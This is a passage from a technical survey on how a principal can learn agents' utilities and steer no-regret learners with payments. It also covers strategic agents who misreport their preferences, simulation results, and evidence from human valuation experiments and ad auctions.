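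A larger bonus reduces deviations but costs more in the rounds when everyone complies. Setting the bonus α to T^(−1/4) balances the two and makes both the share of deviations and the average payment of order T^(−1/4). With C = 1 and a million rounds, the bonus is about 0.032. Each driver deviates in at most 3.2 per cent of rounds and receives at most about 0.063 per round on average.

The average payment goes to zero, but the total grows without bound, so no fixed budget is enough for every length of interaction. Suppose two agents want to coordinate and have settled on the worse of two equilibria. To move them off it, the principal has to promise enough that this outcome stops being an equilibrium. The agents can then collect more than 0.5 from the principal in a round and go back to their old actions. A budget of 50 runs out after at most 100 such rounds, and the agents' regret stays within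 the usual kind of limit.

### Outcomes worth paying for

A principal that doesn't know the agents' utilities can't name a target equilibrium in advance. Zhang and colleagues instead give the principal its own utility function U_0 and have it maximize its average utility minus payments. The principal might then be willing to pay forever for an outcome that isn't an equilibrium.

The natural target for such a principal is a correlated equilibrium with payments. As in an ordinary correlated equilibrium, the principal recommends actions drawn from a distribution μ, and no agent can gain on average by disobeying. But the principal also promises payments, which count towards that gain and can depend on everyone's recommendations and actions. To find the best arrangement, let Q_i(a_i) be the probability of recommending a_i to agent i times the average payment for obeying. The principal then solves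 the linear program

maximize Σ_a μ(a) U_0(a) − Σ_i Σ_{a_i} Q_i(a_i)

subject to

Σ_{a_−i} μ(a_i, a_−i) [U_i(b_i, a_−i) − U_i(a_i, a_−i)] ≤ Q_i(a_i)

for every agent i and every pair of actions a_i and b_i, with μ a probability distribution and all Q_i(a_i) at least 0. The program is linear because Q_i replaces the product of two unknowns, a probability and a payment. If every Q_i is zero, the constraints are those of an ordinary correlated equilibrium.

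Suppose the principal earns 1 whenever both drivers wait and 0 otherwise. Without payments, the best it can do is recommend that both wait half the time and that each driver go alone a quarter of the time, which earns it 0.5 per round. With payments, it can pay each driver 0.1 per round to get both to wait every time, and keep 0.8. If the principal earned less than 0.4 when both wait, it would do better without payments.

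Letting payments depend on the recommendations can also help. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies, where the first agent wants their choices to differ and the second wants them to match. Each cell gives the first agent's utility, then the second's.

| | Second plays X | Second plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| First plays X | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| First plays Y | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

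The principal suffers an enormous loss if both play X and is otherwise indifferent. It can recommend each of the other three profiles with probability 1/3. Only the second agent would want to disobey, and only when told to play X, because the first is then certain to play Y. The principal promises the second agent 1 for obeying in that case, so it pays 1/3 per round on average.

If it had to promise this payment of 1 whenever the first agent played Y and the second played X, whatever it had recommended, the scheme would fail. When told to play Y, the second agent would expect 0.5 from obeying. By playing X instead, it would get 1 either way, from matching if the first agent played X and from the payment if the first played Y. Zhang and colleagues prove that no payments that don't depend on the recommendations can do as well.

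### Learning first and steering second

No principal can count on doing better in the long run than the best correlated equilibrium with payments. The signals and payments it chooses for a round turn that round into a new game. The agents might play a Nash equilibrium of this game every time, and then they would have no regret apart from chance fluctuations. But the principal could produce the same result by drawing the actions itself and recommending them, so it can't earn more on average than the value of the linear program. Over T rounds, chance adds at most order 1/√T per round, with high probability.

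This limit holds against worst-case learners, but particular learners may be easier to exploit. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Deng and colleagues, in which a leader earns more than its Stackelberg value against some common no-regret algorithms.

To approach the limit without knowing the agents' utilities, Zhang and colleagues' principal proceeds in three steps.

1. It learns the game to precision ε with the signal-based method for several no-regret agents.
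2. It solves the linear program for the estimated game.
3. In the remaining rounds, it recommends actions from the solution. If everyone obeys, each agent gets its payment from the solution plus 2ε + ρ. An agent that obeys when someone else doesn't gets 2.

The extra 2ε covers errors in the estimated gaps, and ρ is a bonus like α. For instance, the principal would pay each driver about 0.1 + 2ε + ρ to keep both waiting.

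Suppose the learning stage takes L of the T rounds. The rates below omit factors that depend on the size of the game. The principal loses a share L/T of its earnings while it learns. Its estimates of the agents' utilities are off by about √T/L, because the agents may use up, during the learning stage, all the regret they are allowed over the T rounds. The principal also pays a bonus of ρ per round and loses about 1/(ρ√T) per round to disobedience. With L = T^(3/4) and ρ = T^(−1/4), all four losses are of order T^(−1/4), the same rate as for steering with known utilities.

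The published version of the paper uses a shorter learning stage, of order T^(2/3). This seems to require a stricter limit on regret during that stage than the paper assumes, but the final rate is the same. The factors that the rate leaves out matter more in practice. In the bridge example, learning to within 0.01 is guaranteed only after 500 million rounds, so the drivers would have to meet billions of times before the learning stage became a small part of the total.

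### Learning while steering

Steering also becomes more expensive in games with several moves. The principal can compensate an agent for another's deviation only if the deviation appears in the path of play, which may happen rarely. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* gives an example in which many hunters must all choose stag for a joint hunt to succeed, but each usually acts alone and does better with hare. If everyone starts out playing hare, the principal could pay hunters for choosing stag when acting alone, but those payments would continue after everyone had switched to stag. The principal could instead pay only when a hunter starts the joint hunt and the next one defects, but this happens so rarely that the payment would have to grow with the number of hunters. Under any fixed cap on payments, the principal therefore cannot steer the hunters if there are enough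 of them, even if they have no regret at all.

The cap therefore has to rise with the length of the interaction, T. When someone deviates, the principal pays those who complied an amount of order T^(1/8). When everyone complies, it pays a bonus of order T^(−1/8). Deviations then fall as T^(−1/4), and average payments fall more slowly, as T^(−1/8).

Yorulmaz and Başar combine this payment rule with their method for learning continuation values. Their Learn-Compute-Steer algorithm starts steering before it has finished learning. After t rounds, it has used about t^(3/4) of them for learning, which is 1,000 of the first 10,000 and about 31,600 of the first million. Each time it completes a full set of estimates, it halves the target error and starts a new set.

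In every round the principal also improves its recommendations, using two no-regret algorithms of its own. One proposes distributions over recommendations that are good for the principal, and the other searches for deviations that would benefit the agents under the current estimates. The principal draws its recommendations from the average of all proposals so far. All steering rounds share one context, unlike in the learning tests, so the agents keep what they have learned about obeying.

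Over T rounds, with high probability, the principal's shortfall from the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium and the agents' departures from the prescribed play are both of order T^(−1/4), and average payments are of order T^(−1/8), up to logarithmic factors. Because payments shrink more slowly, the principal's earnings after payments approach those of the best equilibrium only at the rate T^(−1/8). Payments are considerable even with 100 million rounds. With two agents, the bonus is then 0.1 per agent per round, and an agent that obeys when the other doesn't gets 160.

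The benchmark is also lower than that of Zhang and colleagues, because it is the best equilibrium without payments. In the bridge example, it is 0.5 per round instead of 0.8. The next table compares the rates without logarithmic factors.

| Method | Agents' utilities | Principal sees | Target | Shortfall or deviations | Average payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* | Known | Actions in a one-shot game | A given equilibrium | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/4) |
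| Same, several moves | Known | Path of play | A given equilibrium | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) |
| Same, finding the target while steering | Known | Complete plans | Best equilibrium without payments | T^(−1/6) | T^(−1/6) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unknown | Actions in a one-shot game | Best equilibrium with payments | T^(−1/4) | Whatever the target requires |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | Unknown | Path of play | Best equilibrium without payments | T^(−1/4) | T^(−1/8) |

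### Whether steering needs the whole utility function

With a single agent that best-responds, the principal can find its best arrangement without learning the agent's whole utility function. It picks a profit k to keep and promises the agent everything above k, so the payment for action a is U_0(a) − k, or zero if that is negative. If any arrangement would earn the principal more than k, the agent will take an action that leaves the principal exactly k. The principal can therefore use binary search on k to search for the highest achievable profit.

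Suppose A, B and C are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to the principal, and its most profitable option is to pay 0.7 for C and keep 0.3. It first tries to keep a profit of k = 0.5, so it promises 0.5 for C and nothing for B, and the agent stays with A. It then tries k = 0.25, promising 0.25 for B and 0.75 for C, and the agent takes C. After seven rounds, the principal knows the highest possible profit to within 0.01, but it never learns how much the agent prefers A to B. With 1,000 actions, this search would still take seven rounds, while learning every utility by binary search would take about 7,000.

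It is unclear how far this extends to several agents. In the ten-agent game, the principal can work out the price of any one action profile from ten utility differences, one for each agent. But it might have to compare all 1,024 profiles to find the best one, and the best arrangement may be a mixture of several. Zhang and colleagues observe that if the principal already knew the utilities, it could steer to within ε of the optimum in a number of rounds polynomial in n, m and 1/ε. So the dependence on M, the number of action profiles, comes entirely from the learning stage.

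They leave open whether a principal could skip most of that stage. The bit-counting bound doesn't settle this, because it concerns learning every utility, and the principal may need only a few. A proof that steering takes about M rounds would need more than a game with one good action profile hidden among many bad ones. If the agents and the principal all valued the same profile, the principal could find it by looking at its own utility function. The proof would need a game in which the principal's own preferences give no clue to the good profile and the agents' responses to payments don't quickly reveal it.

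## Agents who plan ahead or hide what they want

All the methods so far assume that an agent's choices do not depend on what the principal will offer later. An agent that knows the principal is learning from its choices may refuse offers it would otherwise accept, because each refusal raises the next offer.

Suppose the agent has utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for A, B and C, and the principal gains 1 per round when the agent plays B instead of A. The principal plans to find the gap between the agent's utilities for A and B by binary search, then pay that amount for B in every later round. The gap is 0.3, but the agent acts as if it were 0.8.

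| Round | Promised for B | Agent plays | B's gap seems to lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | A | 0.75 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | B | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | B | 0.75 and 0.8125 |
| 5 | 0.781 | A | 0.781 and 0.8125 |
| 6 | 0.797 | A | 0.797 and 0.8125 |
| 7 | 0.805 | B | 0.797 and 0.805 |

The principal ends up paying 0.805 per round instead of 0.305. The agent loses 0.2 by refusing the first offer but soon recovers it from the higher offers that follow. Over the seven rounds, it earns 1.59 more than it would by always playing A, while an honest agent earns 0.29 more. After that, the deceptive agent earns 0.5 more per round than the honest one.

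A principal that only wants to know the gap can fix its payments in advance. If it promises 1/128, 2/128 and so on up to 127/128 for B, no refusal changes a later offer, so the agent has no reason to refuse anything above 0.3. This method is as precise as the search, but it takes 127 rounds instead of seven and costs about 58 in payments instead of 1.5. It also fails if the agent expects the principal to use the result. To imitate a gap of 0.8, the agent would have to refuse 64 profitable offers, giving up 16 in total, but it would recover that in about 32 later rounds if each paid an extra 0.5.

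### Patient and impatient buyers

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this conflict between a seller who posts a price each round and a buyer who knows the seller's algorithm. If the buyer rejects every price above some tiny amount, a seller who uses an ordinary no-regret algorithm learns to charge no more than that amount. The seller then has no regret in the usual sense, because no other fixed price would have earned more given those refusals. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

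The outcome depends on how much the buyer discounts the future. If a gain t rounds from now counts γ^t times as much as a gain today, the weights of all rounds add up to about T_γ = 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the buyer's horizon, and it is 10 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

For a buyer with a fixed value v, their seller starts at a price of 1, multiplies it by β after each rejection and keeps it after each acceptance. In a long game, a buyer that accepts price p from now on gets (v − p)/(1 − γ), and one that holds out for one more round gets γ(v − βp)/(1 − γ). The buyer therefore accepts once

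p ≤ v (1 − γ)/(1 − γβ).

For 10,000 rounds, their choice of β is about 0.99. A buyer with γ = 0.9 then refuses to buy until the price falls to 92 per cent of its value v, and a buyer with γ = 0.99 waits until it falls to about 50 per cent. A seller that knew γ could calculate v from the accepted price. A seller that doesn't know γ loses at most on the order of T_γ√T over T rounds.

When the buyer's value varies from round to round, the seller tries each price many times before settling on one. The long trial improves the estimates and discourages lying, because a buyer who lies has to forgo purchases they want throughout the trial.

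Amin and colleagues also prove that any seller loses at least T_γ/12 in the worst case. If the buyer doesn't discount, T_γ equals T, so the worst-case loss averages at least 1/12 per round, whatever learning method the seller uses. A seller can soon learn the buyer's values by drawing prices at random, because the buyer then answers truthfully. But once the seller uses those answers to set prices, a patient buyer has a reason to answer untruthfully.

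### Acting on information late

A principal can make lying less attractive by waiting before it uses what it has seen. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider a principal that commits to ignoring each response for D rounds. A lie can then pay off only after D rounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything the agent could gain from that point on is worth at most γ^D/(1 − γ) today, so the agent never gives up more than this in the current round. To keep the sacrifice below ε, a delay of

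D = T_γ ln(T_γ/ε)

rounds is enough. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 70 rounds.

Delay works well with binary search. An agent willing to give up at most 0.01 can lie only when the payment is within 0.01 of the gap, so its lies shift the estimate by about 0.01 at most. The principal can run the searches for A, B and C side by side, so the seven steps take about 500 rounds. Learning from an impatient agent that plans ahead is therefore much easier than learning from a worst-case no-regret agent, for which the guarantee requires 299,000 rounds. A more patient agent takes longer. With γ = 0.99, the delay is 922 rounds and the whole search takes about 6,500.

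The agent has to know about the delay and believe that the principal will keep to it. The principal also needs some idea of γ. For some games, Haghtalab and colleagues remove this requirement by running several copies of the algorithm with increasingly long delays and keeping only the conclusions that the copies agree on.

Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, apply delay to a harder problem, in which the agent knows the principal's algorithm and has preferences that change at random from round to round. The principal sees only its own rewards and what the agent reports about its preferences, not the preferences themselves or the agent's actions. Because the principal makes no separate payments, it can learn the agent's rewards only up to scale and an additive constant, as with recommendations. With enough delay, the number of samples needed to learn them grows only as a power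 of log(1/ε).

No fixed delay works for all agents, because D grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Discounting is a natural assumption for a customer who may leave at any time, but less so for a firm that expects to deal with the same regulator for decades.

### Imitating someone else's preferences

An agent can also deceive the principal by always acting as someone with different preferences would. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defender who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. A poacher who meets the patrol loses 1. In an ordinary season, an attack that avoids the patrol is worth 1 in either area. In a high season, it is worth 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2. The defender doesn't know which season it is.

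In a high season, the defender does best to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average of 0. In an ordinary season, the defender does best to divide its time equally. A high-season poacher can therefore get the defender to divide its time equally by always attacking where an ordinary-season poacher would. The poacher then earns an average of 1 per attack.

Further observation doesn't help, because the imitation is perfect. The defender can instead change how it responds to what looks like ordinary-season behaviour. If it patrols area 1 very slightly more than area 2, a genuine ordinary-season poacher attacks area 2. An impostor would have to do the same, and would lose on average. This lowers the defender's payoff by about 0.005 per round in ordinary seasons and removes the reason to pretend. In general, however, even finding a policy close to the best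 one of this kind is NP-hard. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020), the follower looks for the best false utility function to imitate, without being limited to a list of plausible types.

In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue that such models make deception too easy. If the principal has to learn from the agent's choices, the agent can deceive it only by repeatedly making choices it doesn't like. The paper studies a regulator that pays travellers to choose a greener option and offers more to those who seem reluctant. A keen cyclist can get a higher offer by acting like a motorist, but that means cycling less.

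Let c be the least that the imitation costs per round, R the difference the incentives can make to the cyclist's expected utility, and I a measure of how easily a single choice distinguishes the two kinds of traveller. Araldo and colleagues prove that imitation cannot pay in round t if

t < 1 + (2/I)(c/R)².

The harder it is to tell travellers apart, the longer this protection lasts, so slow learning helps the regulator here too. In simulations based on travel choices in London, travellers lost more than they gained by imitating another profile. But the model assumes that a traveller chooses one profile at the start and keeps to it. A traveller who imitated a motorist only until the offer rose might do better. The guarantee also no longer holds after enough rounds.

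### What a limit on regret rules out

The no-regret assumption allows some deception, such as the slight misstatement behind the lower bound of C²/(4ε²) rounds. How much more it allows depends on the principal's method. In the binary search at the start of this section, the agent refuses four offers that it would gain from accepting. These refusals give it a total regret of 1.63, which does not grow as the agent keeps collecting 0.805 for B. A regret limit of √T therefore permits this deception in any game of more than a few rounds.

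The zero-sum method, which keeps lowering the payment for whatever the agent plays, is harder to deceive within the regret limit. Suppose the agent always acts as if B were worth 0.1 instead of 0.6. The average payments for A, B and C then settle near 0.5, 1.3 and 1.2, so the three actions are really worth 1.4, 1.9 and 1.4 to the agent. It plays each about a third of the time and earns 1.57 on average, so its regret grows by 0.33 per round. Over 299,000 rounds with C = 1, the limit is 547, which the agent exceeds after about 1,600 rounds. In general, misstating B's utility by d adds 2d/3 to regret each round, so the agent can stay within the limit only if d is at most about 1.5C/√T, or 0.003 in this example.

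The deceptive agent still earns as much as an honest one would, 1.57 per round. Regret measures what the agent would have earned from B if the payments had stayed the same, but the principal would have lowered B's payment if the agent had played B more. The agent thus loses almost nothing by deceiving the principal during learning, and it gains 0.5 per round if the principal later pays the estimated gap for B. A self-interested agent that understood the method would therefore break the no-regret assumption.

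Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study how much damage a limited amount of deception can do. A leader tries to learn one number that describes a follower's preferences. The follower knows the leader's learning rule and can depart from its best immediate response, but the total utility it gives up over T rounds can't exceed a budget C_T. The leader's total loss is then of order

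max{log T, min{C_T, T}}.

A simple averaging rule achieves this even when the budget is unknown. The lower bound holds because, if the leader could distinguish two similar followers too well, one of them would gain by copying the other.

The result also implies that the leader's average squared error is at most of order C_T/T when the budget C_T is between log T and T. If the budget grows as √T, as the usual regret limit does, the typical error shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), and about 1/ε⁴ rounds are enough for precision ε. If the budget grows in proportion to T, the leader's loss per round doesn't shrink.

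A little manipulation can even help the leader. In one example, a crude learning rule estimates the follower's number at 46 per cent of its true value, while the follower wants the estimate to be three times the true value. With a small budget, the follower raises the estimate to 48 per cent, which makes the leader better off.

### Whether an agent would choose to have no regret

A no-regret algorithm is attractive to an agent that can't predict the principal, because its guarantee holds whatever the principal does. But Deng and colleagues found that a principal can exploit some of these algorithms. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* shows that an agent with no swap regret prevents this. Swap regret measures how much the agent would have gained if, for each action, it had been able to replace every use of that action with another.

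Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang prove a similar result in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) for agents that best-respond to well-calibrated forecasts of the principal's strategy. The principal can learn to earn as much as if it had known the agent's utilities from the start, but no more. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) presents no-regret bidding algorithms that also protect bidders from a strategic auctioneer.

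These safeguards stop a principal from exploiting the way an agent learns, but they don't compensate the agent for what it could gain by hiding its preferences the way the high-season poacher does.

### Misreporting to one's own software

People who use learning software can deceive a principal even if the software is honest. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who enter their preferences into no-regret agents that play for them. In one example, two firms decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. If both firms report this cost truthfully, their agents learn to produce 1/6 each, and each firm earns 1/36 per round.

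If one firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8, the agent produces 1/4. The other firm's agent cuts output to 1/8 in response, and the firm that lied earns 1/32. It would have earned 9/256 by producing 3/16 against the rival's 1/8, so by its true costs it has a regret of 1/256 per round. But it still earns more than it would if its agent knew the true cost and had no regret, because the rival wouldn't then have cut output. When both firms misreport, they settle on reported costs of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each, less than if both had been honest.

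Kolumbus and Nisan prove that such incentives to misreport are common. For example, suppose one player has an action that is best whatever the others do, but would do better by publicly committing to a different one. If users can misreport freely enough, that player gains by misreporting to its own agent.

A principal that studied the firms' software would find no violation of the no-regret assumption, because each agent has little regret under the utilities it was given. The methods for no-regret agents would accurately recover those reported utilities, with unit costs of 2/5 instead of the true 1/2. Users may also let their agents pay each other, which *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows can be profitable. A principal that didn't know about these payments would count them as part of the agents' utilities.

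## What simulations have tested

The guarantees for learning agents require so many rounds because they have to hold for the worst agent that the assumptions allow. Simulations test a method on a particular agent instead, so they can show how well it works against common learning rules and how large the constants omitted from the theorems are. They can't show whether real agents meet the assumptions, because programmers design the simulated agents to meet them.

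Four sets of simulations are relevant to the methods described so far, but only the first two in the table measure how accurately the principal learns what the agents want.

| Simulation | Game | How the agents behave | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Random games, usually 10 by 10 | Logit response with known λ | Error in the follower's utilities |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Three agents with cubic costs | Exact equilibrium, with added noise | Error in the cost coefficients, and the principal's loss |
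| Scheid and colleagues | One agent with five actions | Exact best response | The principal's loss |
| Yorulmaz and Başar | Stag Hunt and Kuhn poker | A standard no-regret method | Obedience, outcomes and payments |

### A noisy follower

Wu and colleagues could not get existing data on how people play security games, so they generated games at random. By default, the leader and the follower have ten actions each, the follower has λ = 8, and the results are averages over five games. The leader plays each of its actions equally often. The error is the average mistake in the estimates of the follower's utilities, up to strategic equivalence.

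For values of λ between 0.5 and 16, the error falls steadily as the number of rounds, T, grows. It falls more slowly at low λ, which fits the predicted rate of 1/(λ√T). Some of the simulations run for 10 million rounds, or a million for each of the leader's ten actions. If the follower takes an action 5 per cent of the time, the sampling error in the follower's estimated utility for that action is about 0.0005. With 10,000 rounds, this error would be about 0.017, which is good enough for many purposes.

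The results on larger games fit the theory less well than Wu and colleagues suggest. They report that with a fixed number of rounds, the error grows almost linearly with the number of leader actions, and they say their theorem predicts this. But in the theorem, the number of rounds is proportional to the number of leader actions divided by the square of the error, so with the rounds fixed, the error should grow only with the square root of the number of actions. The two patterns can look alike over a small range of sizes, but truly linear growth would count against the theorem.

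Knowing the structure of a game makes learning much faster. In a security game, the attacker's utility from a target depends only on how often the leader protects that target, so a game with ten targets has 20 unknown numbers instead of 100.

Wu and colleagues also compared leader strategies, spreading a million rounds over either the leader's ten pure strategies or much larger sets of random mixtures. The pure strategies gave much smaller errors, especially at low λ. One reason is that random mixtures of ten actions resemble each other, so the follower responds to them in similar ways. The comparison probably exaggerates the pure strategies' advantage over the two largest sets, of 100,000 and a million mixtures, because Wu and colleagues had to switch to a fitting method for those that may miss the best solution.

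### Agents who choose on a continuous scale

Vasileiou and colleagues simulate three agents who each choose a number between −1 and 1. The principal wants every agent to choose 0.5. Each agent's marginal cost has ten coefficients, so the principal has 30 to learn. The estimator receives the principal's incentives with a random error of variance 0.1.

In ten runs, the squared error in the coefficients falls about as fast as the predicted 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. At this rate, going from 10,000 rounds to a million cuts the squared error by a factor of 10 and the error by a factor of about 3. The principal's average loss and number of probes also follow the predicted rates. The estimates still converge when the measurement error is uniformly distributed or takes only the values 0.1 and −0.1.

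This success depends on the principal knowing that the costs are cubic. To get the first and third agents to choose 0.5, it has to pay them about 6.4 per unit. The random incentives it tries have an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so they land near the right combination about sixty times less often than near zero. The principal therefore learns mostly from how the agents behave under other incentives, and uses the cubic formula to infer how they would respond to the right ones.

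The version for agents whose own responses are noisy also follows the predicted rates, but those rates leave out a large constant factor. A probe counts only if the third of its three responses is at least 0.7 from the ends of the range, so all three agents must choose values between −0.3 and 0.3 in that response. With the costs and probes in this simulation, only about 4 per cent of probes should pass, which would give the principal one usable observation about every 75 rounds of probing.

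### When the assumed model is wrong

In another simulation, Vasileiou and colleagues give the principal the wrong formula for two agents' marginal costs. The true marginal costs are made up of sine curves, but the principal fits cubic polynomials to them. The error in its incentives falls at first and then levels off above zero.

This is a fairly easy test, because a cubic can approximate these marginal costs to within about 0.02 over the range of possible choices, and the larger of the two incentives the principal needs is about 2.2. Costs that jump at some point, like those of a household that has to switch on a second heater, would be harder to approximate.

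In Wu and colleagues' experiments, every simulated follower obeys the logit rule and the leader knows λ. The experiments therefore don't test robustness beyond the strict logit model, although the paper's abstract says they suggest it.

### A principal that wants a profit

Scheid and colleagues compare their principal, which finds the necessary payments by binary search, with one that knows them from the start. The agent has five actions and always chooses the best one for itself given the payments. The two principals lose almost the same amount, while an earlier method by Dogan and colleagues does worse and solves an optimization problem in every round.

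One would expect the near tie from the theorem's constants. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the search takes 70 of them. If the principal's average rewards from different actions differ by at most 1, the theorem limits the extra loss from having to learn the payments to about 137. The standard algorithm for learning the principal's own rewards is guaranteed to lose at most about 5,400.

A simulation would be more informative for the other version, in which the available actions change from round to round. In that version, d numbers describe each action, and the agent's utility is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The principal can compare only the available actions, which makes the search for the weights harder. The search is proven to take at most 192 d log(dT) rounds. For d = 5 and a game of T = 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 10,400 rounds, which is longer than the game.

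### Steering agents that learn

The agents in all these simulations already know their own utilities. For agents that learn from experience, Zhang and colleagues support their method with proofs but no simulations. Yorulmaz and Başar simulate their Learn-Compute-Steer algorithm, in which the principal learns the game while it steers.

The simulated agents use CFR+, a no-regret method designed for solving games such as poker. At each decision point, the agent keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play. It resets negative totals to zero and plays each action with probability proportional to its total. The resets allow an action that did badly in the past to come back into use quickly. These agents should therefore respond to new payments sooner than multiplicative-weights agents with a long history of play, so they are probably easier to steer.

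The first game is Stag Hunt, with the following utilities.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunts stag | 1, 1 | 0, 0.7 |
| First hunts hare | 0.7, 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The principal aims to maximize the agents' average utility, which is highest when both hunt stag. In 20 runs, the agents begin to follow its recommendations after the first few updates. The recommendations improve more slowly. They start nearly uniform over the four outcomes and shift towards stag for both agents over tens of thousands of rounds.

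However, the principal could succeed in this game without learning anything about the agents. As Yorulmaz and Başar point out, its favourite outcome is already an equilibrium. Suppose it ignored the agents' utilities and recommended its preferred outcomes increasingly often. At the start, an agent told to hunt stag would expect 0.5 from obeying and 0.65 from hunting hare, so any bonus above 0.15 would make it obey. The bonus in the theorem is about 0.26 for a game of this length. Obeying becomes even more attractive as the recommendations shift towards stag.

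A principal that followed the proof exactly would have learned nothing in the rounds shown. With C = 1, a basic payment of B = 2 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the proof requires more than 20 million rounds for the first payment test alone. In the simulation, the algorithm spends only about 3,500 rounds on learning by the time it has steered for 50,000. Yorulmaz and Başar measure how well the agents obey and what the principal earns and pays, but not how accurately the principal estimates the agents' utilities. A game in which the principal's favourite outcome was far from an equilibrium would test the learning stage better.

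The second game is Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one of three cards and can make a single bet. In ten runs of 50,000 steering rounds, disobedience, payments and the principal's shortfall all decline after an initial period. Yorulmaz and Başar take this as support for their theorem, but a decline alone is weak evidence for the theorem's specific rates. At those rates, ten times as many rounds should reduce disobedience and the shortfall by 44 per cent and payments by 25 per cent.

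Kuhn poker is tiny compared with real games, but learning its players' utilities could still take a very long time. Each player has six decision points with two actions each, which makes 4,096 combinations of plans and 70,656 separate queries. With the same settings as before, the proof guarantees estimates accurate to within one chip only after about 2 × 10¹⁵ rounds. The simulation suggests that steering can work in far fewer rounds, at least with agents that adapt quickly.

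The gap between guarantee and practice may be just as wide for Zhang and colleagues' zero-sum method. In the earlier three-action example, a best-responding agent revealed its utilities to within 0.01 in about a dozen rounds, while the method guarantees that accuracy only after 299,000. Simulations with multiplicative weights and other common learning rules could show how many rounds, between these two figures, a typical learning agent needs.

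## Evidence from people and language models

Unlike simulated agents, people and language models may not behave as the theorems assume. Both make systematic errors that a principal could mistake for preferences.

### Asking people for a price

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a procedure, usually called BDM, that is a common way to measure what something is worth to a person. For example, the owner of a mug states the lowest price they would accept for it. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the stated one, the owner sells the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise, they keep it.

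The owner does best to state the true value, because the statement affects whether the mug sells but not the price. An owner who values the mug at 2 but asks for 3 misses a profitable sale whenever the draw falls between 2 and 3. BDM in effect makes the owner every possible offer at once and carries out one of them, so it resembles the list of 127 payments that a principal can fix in advance.

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure on an item whose value to the subjects was already known. BDM failed to recover that value, which Cason and Plott attribute to subjects misunderstanding the rules. Many behaved as though BDM were a first-price auction, in which a seller receives the price they asked for. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*,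 broadly replicated the results.

This mistake can greatly distort the measured value while costing the subject little. Suppose the item is worth 2 to the seller and the experimenter draws a price uniformly between 0 and 6. A seller who expects to receive their own asking price will think it best to ask for 4, so the experimenter records twice the true value. Under the actual rules, asking for 4 instead of 2 loses the seller an average of 1 when the price falls between 2 and 4, which happens a third of the time. Their expected earnings therefore fall only from 3.33 to 3. If payoffs are rescaled so that 6 becomes 1, a seller who repeated the mistake every round could stay within a regret limit of √T for about 320 rounds.

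Payments for actions are simpler for people to respond to than BDM, because an agent that sees 0.4 promised for B only has to decide whether to take it. But clear rules may not be enough to reveal a fixed utility function. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and Cason and Plott showed that misunderstanding BDM can produce such a gap. *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary...* replies with an experiment that used a list of prices and identified which subjects had understood the incentives. As the title indicates, the gap doesn't require misunderstanding. If it carries over to actions, a commuter used to the train might need 4 euros to switch to the bus, but once used to the bus might keep taking it for 2. The principal's estimate would then depend on which action the agent started from.

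### Inferring advertisers' values from their bids

Search engines sell advertising space by auction and see every bid, but not what a click is worth to the advertiser. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer this value by assuming that advertisers have low regret. For each possible value per click, they calculate the regret, which is how much more the advertiser would have earned with the best fixed bid. They then keep every combination of value and regret that fits the bids.

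Suppose an advertiser's bids brought 10 clicks for a total of 8 euros. A higher fixed bid would have brought 12 clicks for 12 euros, and a lower one 7 clicks for 5 euros. An advertiser with no regret didn't want two more clicks at 2 euros each, so a click is worth at most 2 euros. They also didn't want to give up three clicks to save 3 euros, so a click is worth at least 1 euro. If the advertiser's total regret may be as high as 0.60 euros, the range widens to between 0.80 and 2.30 euros.

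The auction already charges money for clicks, so no principal has to add payments. The method also assumes much more about utility than the methods for paying agents do. It assumes that an advertiser's utility is the number of clicks times the value per click, minus the price paid, so only the value per click is unknown. With N auctions and mild assumptions about how clicks and prices depend on bids, the error in the set of possible values and regrets shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. About 1/ε³ auctions are therefore enough for a precision of ε.

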